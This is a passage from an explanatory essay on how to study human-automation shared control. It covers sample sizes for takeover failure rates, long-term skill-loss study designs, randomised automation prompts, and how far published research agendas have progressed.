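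Suppose a carmaker wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 drivers fail to recover from a first surprise. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance that n drivers would all recover is 0.999ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 2,995. The carmaker therefore needs about 3,000 first surprises without a single failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If some drivers do fail, it needs more:

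| Drivers who fail to recover | First surprises needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |

A typical user study of shared control has about 10 participants, so reaching 3,000 people would take about 300 such studies. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is also not a very strict standard. If a million cars each surprised their driver once a year, up to 1,000 drivers a year would fail to recover.

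Researchers can learn more from each person by measuring how close they came to failing. Suppose 50 drivers stop an average of 55 metres short of an obstacle, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 metres. If the distances follow a bell curve, about 1 driver in 8,000 would hit the obstacle, and researchers could estimate this without staging 3,000 surprises.

But the estimate depends heavily on the standard deviation, which can't be measured precisely with 50 people. If the measured value is 15 metres, the true value could easily be 18, and then about 1 driver in 900 would hit the obstacle. Takeover times also don't follow a bell curve, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. Measuring the margin therefore works well for comparing two designs but doesn't reliably show how often people fail.

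Wickens raises a different doubt in the article by Hancock and colleagues. In a 2010 analysis, he and his co-authors found that automation which improved routine performance didn't necessarily make people worse at handling failures. He suggests that good displays, or training people to "expect the unexpected", may protect them. If so, engineers may be able to make surprises less harmful before anyone has measured how harmful they are, though they would still need the surprise tests to find out whether the training worked.

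No single laboratory is likely to test 3,000 people, but many could together. Each could add the same failure to the end of an experiment it was already running, with the same warning time and the same definition of a failed recovery. The 129 takeover studies that Zhang and colleagues collected would have reached the total if 24 drivers in each had faced the same first unexpected failure. Laboratories would have to agree on one or two designs, because spreading 3,000 people over ten designs leaves 300 for each, which is enough to show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

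Systems already in use produce many more surprises than laboratories can. Companies could pool logs of how people handled these surprises, but the logs have to include successes as well as failures so that researchers can calculate a failure rate. Twenty failed takeovers are 1 in 1,000 if drivers were asked to take over 20,000 times, and 1 in 10 if they were asked 200 times. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report incidents confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Voluntary reports like these are useful for finding unfamiliar problems, but they can't be used to calculate rates because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

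A useful log would also record the software version and whether the user had experienced a failure before. Some failures would still be missing from the log, because if a car drifts without warning and corrects itself before the driver notices, the car and the driver might both fail to record it.

### Months with the automation, and weeks without

Problems seen in a one-hour experiment may disappear as people get used to a machine, and new ones may appear. Hagenow and colleagues imagine a robot that is very good at making coffee and terrible at making tea, whose owner gradually drinks more coffee. The robot's success rate would rise, even though it had not improved and its owner was drinking less tea.

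In a study that lasts months, the machine may change before the study ends. If a carmaker updates the software in the fourth month and drivers behave differently in the fifth, the cause may be their greater experience or the update. By the time the results appear, the company may no longer sell the tested version.

Researchers can partly separate the effects of experience from those of software updates by having people start in different months. On any given day, some participants will have one month of experience and others six, all with the same software, so differences between them are more likely to come from experience. The results may still not apply to a very different machine, but habits such as looking away probably outlast most updates.

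Long studies are possible. The European research project L3Pilot published one in 2021, *L3 L4 long term study about user experiences*, on cars that drive themselves under certain conditions. But finding out what people think of a system after long use doesn't show whether they can still manage without it.

To answer that, researchers need periods without automation, as well as a comparison group that never has it. The scores below are invented, with 100 as the average for manual driving at the start:

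| Test of manual driving | Group with automation | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 100 | 100 |
| After six months, on the first day by hand | 90 | 102 |
| After two more weeks by hand | 99 | 102 |

The comparison group improved by two points, perhaps because they had taken the test before. The automation therefore seems to have lowered the other group's scores by 12 points, not 10, and that group regained nine of those points within two weeks. A study without the middle test would have missed most of the loss. Studies of doctors who have used AI for months disagree about whether the doctors lose skill, and they would be easier to interpret if they used this design.

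Testing people's manual skills also gives them practice. The National Academies cite research in which periods of manual work helped people keep their skills, so a study that tests everyone each month may prevent the skill loss it is meant to measure. Researchers could test some participants monthly and others only at the end. If the monthly group did better, the result would also show that a little regular practice helps preserve skills.

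### Comparing similar miles

Motorway miles make supervised driving look safer than it is in a simple comparison of crash rates. The same problem arises wherever people choose when to use a machine. For example, a programmer may give an agent the routine changes and keep the difficult ones.

Matching the miles by road, weather and driver removes much of this bias, but not the part caused by differences that nobody recorded. For example, a driver may switch the automation off on seeing a lorry swerve. The next mile is then manual and unusually dangerous, but the records show the same road and weather as the mile before.

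Matching can also hide real effects. Automation may lead people to take the motorway instead of a country road, which is a benefit, or to drive when they are tired, which is a harm. A comparison that holds the road and the driver's condition constant leaves out both effects.

Random prompts would deal with the unrecorded differences. At the start of each motorway trip, the car could decide at random whether to suggest using the automation, while leaving the choice to the driver. Suppose drivers use it for 80% of the miles after a suggestion and 30% without one, and brake hard 9 times per 1,000 miles in the first case and 10 in the second. The suggestion changed the use of automation by 50 percentage points and hard braking by one event per 1,000 miles. Dividing the second by the first gives

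−1 / 0.5 = −2

so the automation prevented about two hard-braking events for every 1,000 miles on which the suggestion made the difference. This assumes that the suggestion affects braking only through the use of the automation. It would be wrong if the message itself made drivers more careful.

The method needs more miles than a direct comparison because many drivers ignore the suggestion. If people driving by hand crash once per million miles and automation prevents a fifth of those crashes, researchers would need about 1.4 billion miles with the suggestion and as many without it. Half a million cars that each cover 6,000 motorway miles a year would cover the total in under a year, which a large carmaker could manage but a university could not.

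### Why not avoid the middle?

Some people would say that researchers already know enough to recommend avoiding the middle. People are poor at monitoring automation, and several carmakers have given up on Level 3. The National Academies add that intermediate levels of automation improve situation awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the problems of being out of the loop. A designer might conclude that people should do a task by hand until a machine can do all of it.

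This is good advice in some cases, such as a car that would give a driver who is reading three seconds to take over. It fails as a general rule because fully manual and fully automatic control may be worse or unavailable. US fighter aircraft have a system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and leaves the flying to the pilot the rest of the time. It has a reputation for saving lives, though the committee notes that it may also make pilots complacent. Removing it would leave pilots without protection, and full automation would require a different aircraft.

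Sometimes the law or official policy requires people to stay involved. According to the National Academies, the US Department of Defense requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But in cyber defence, a machine may have to act faster than a person can approve. Someone who needs both human judgement and machine speed can't choose fully manual or fully automatic control.

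Even companies that try to go straight to full automation may end up with humans and automation sharing the task. Remote staff for driverless taxis, for example, still answer thousands of requests a week.

Avoiding the middle also requires knowledge about it, because a designer who rejects a supervised system in favour of manual control has to believe that supervision would cause worse problems than the mistakes people make by hand. Nobody has made that comparison fairly for cars. The committee recommends more research on how people and AI can share tasks at intermediate levels.

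### Too little data or the wrong concepts?

Jamieson and Skraaning, by contrast, blame faulty concepts rather than a lack of data, and doubt that more studies built on levels of automation will help. The National Academies side with Kaber and Endsley, who defend the levels partly because the levels clarify what "semi-autonomous" means and because every designer has to decide how much to automate. Neither reason addresses the complaint that the levels predict poorly.

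Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by checking whether a model's predictions improve as data accumulate. Suppose a model based on levels of automation is wrong by 30% on average when researchers test it on new tasks. If its error falls to 22% with twice as many studies and to 16% with four times as many, the main problem was a shortage of data. If the error stays near 30%, more data of the same kind won't help, and researchers should try other concepts.

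The same test could settle other arguments about concepts, such as whether to think of AI systems as tools or teammates. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers "supertools", because calling them teammates may mislead users about what they can do. The National Academies defend the idea of a team and point out that search teams already include dogs and drones, which need not search the way people do. Both sides have argued mostly from examples, but they could instead use their concepts to predict how people will perform with a new system and see whose predictions are more accurate.

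Studies would stay useful for longer if researchers recorded what happened in a form that doesn't depend on one theory. If researchers later stopped classifying automation by level, they could still use a log of who noticed a fault, who chose the response and how many seconds each step took, but not a table that lists only "level 4" and an average score.

Jamieson and Skraaning may be right that complex plants behave in ways no general model can foresee. In that case every concept would fail to predict what happens on new tasks, and designers would have to test each important system in a realistic simulator with its real operators. That would be expensive, but designers would be better off knowing they had to do it than relying on a ranking.

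### What researchers have asked for

Researchers have published several lists of the studies they want. In 2012, engineers at Delft University of Technology who worked on haptic shared control complained that most experiments compared it with manual control rather than with automation, and often assumed that the automation was perfect. They asked for research on long-term use, trust, reliance and the retention of skills. The three later lists come from different groups and overlap with theirs:

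| Agenda | Main requests | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delft engineers, 2012 | Comparisons with automation; long-term use; retained skills | Some comparisons, all short; no long-term study of haptic shared control |
| Hancock and colleagues, 2013 | Quantitative predictions from control theory and other established theories; whether person or machine should trigger changes; better displays and training for the unexpected | Partial answers on who should trigger changes; no general predictive model |
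| National Academies, 2022 | Predictive models for normal running and failures; sharing of tasks; effects on skills and training | Too early to judge, since even the nearest goals run to 2027 |
| Hagenow and colleagues, 2026 | Richer interaction; safety guarantees for systems that learn; help with unfamiliar tasks; generative models built for sharing control; benchmarks | Published this year; a few specialised benchmarks exist |

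The 2013 request about who should trigger changes to the automation has had the clearest response. The National Academies cite a 2021 review by Calhoun, which found that people generally performed better, had a lower workload and were more satisfied when they made the changes themselves. Calhoun cautioned that there were few studies.

Researchers have done much less to meet the request for quantitative predictions. In 2022 the National Academies concluded that researchers had described what makes people and AI work well together but had not developed any of this work into computational models. The pilot model that Uzun and Yildiz use to limit unsafe assistance is a step in that direction, though they have tested it only in simulation.

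The National Academies also propose quantities that such models could predict. One is the time an AI system takes to resolve its uncertainty, divided by the time available. If a car has four seconds to act and takes two to work out whether an object is a barrier, the ratio is 0.5. The committee wants the ratio far below 1. Another is the over-promise rate, the share of situations in which a system does less than people expected. A company could lower this rate by promising less. The committee accepts this because users would then know better when to rely on the system. But a low rate wouldn't show that the system was useful.

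The most neglected request is for studies of long-term use. The engineers in Delft asked for them in 2012, and fourteen years later Hagenow and colleagues still describe the effects of long-term use on people's habits as poorly understood. Research on supervised driving has made some progress, with a few studies lasting weeks or months, but these had few drivers.

Hagenow and colleagues, who wrote the newest list of recommendations, report that most experiments have few participants, but none of their five recommendations sets a minimum number. Shared benchmarks would make small studies easier to combine, and each study could end with the same failure test for little extra effort.
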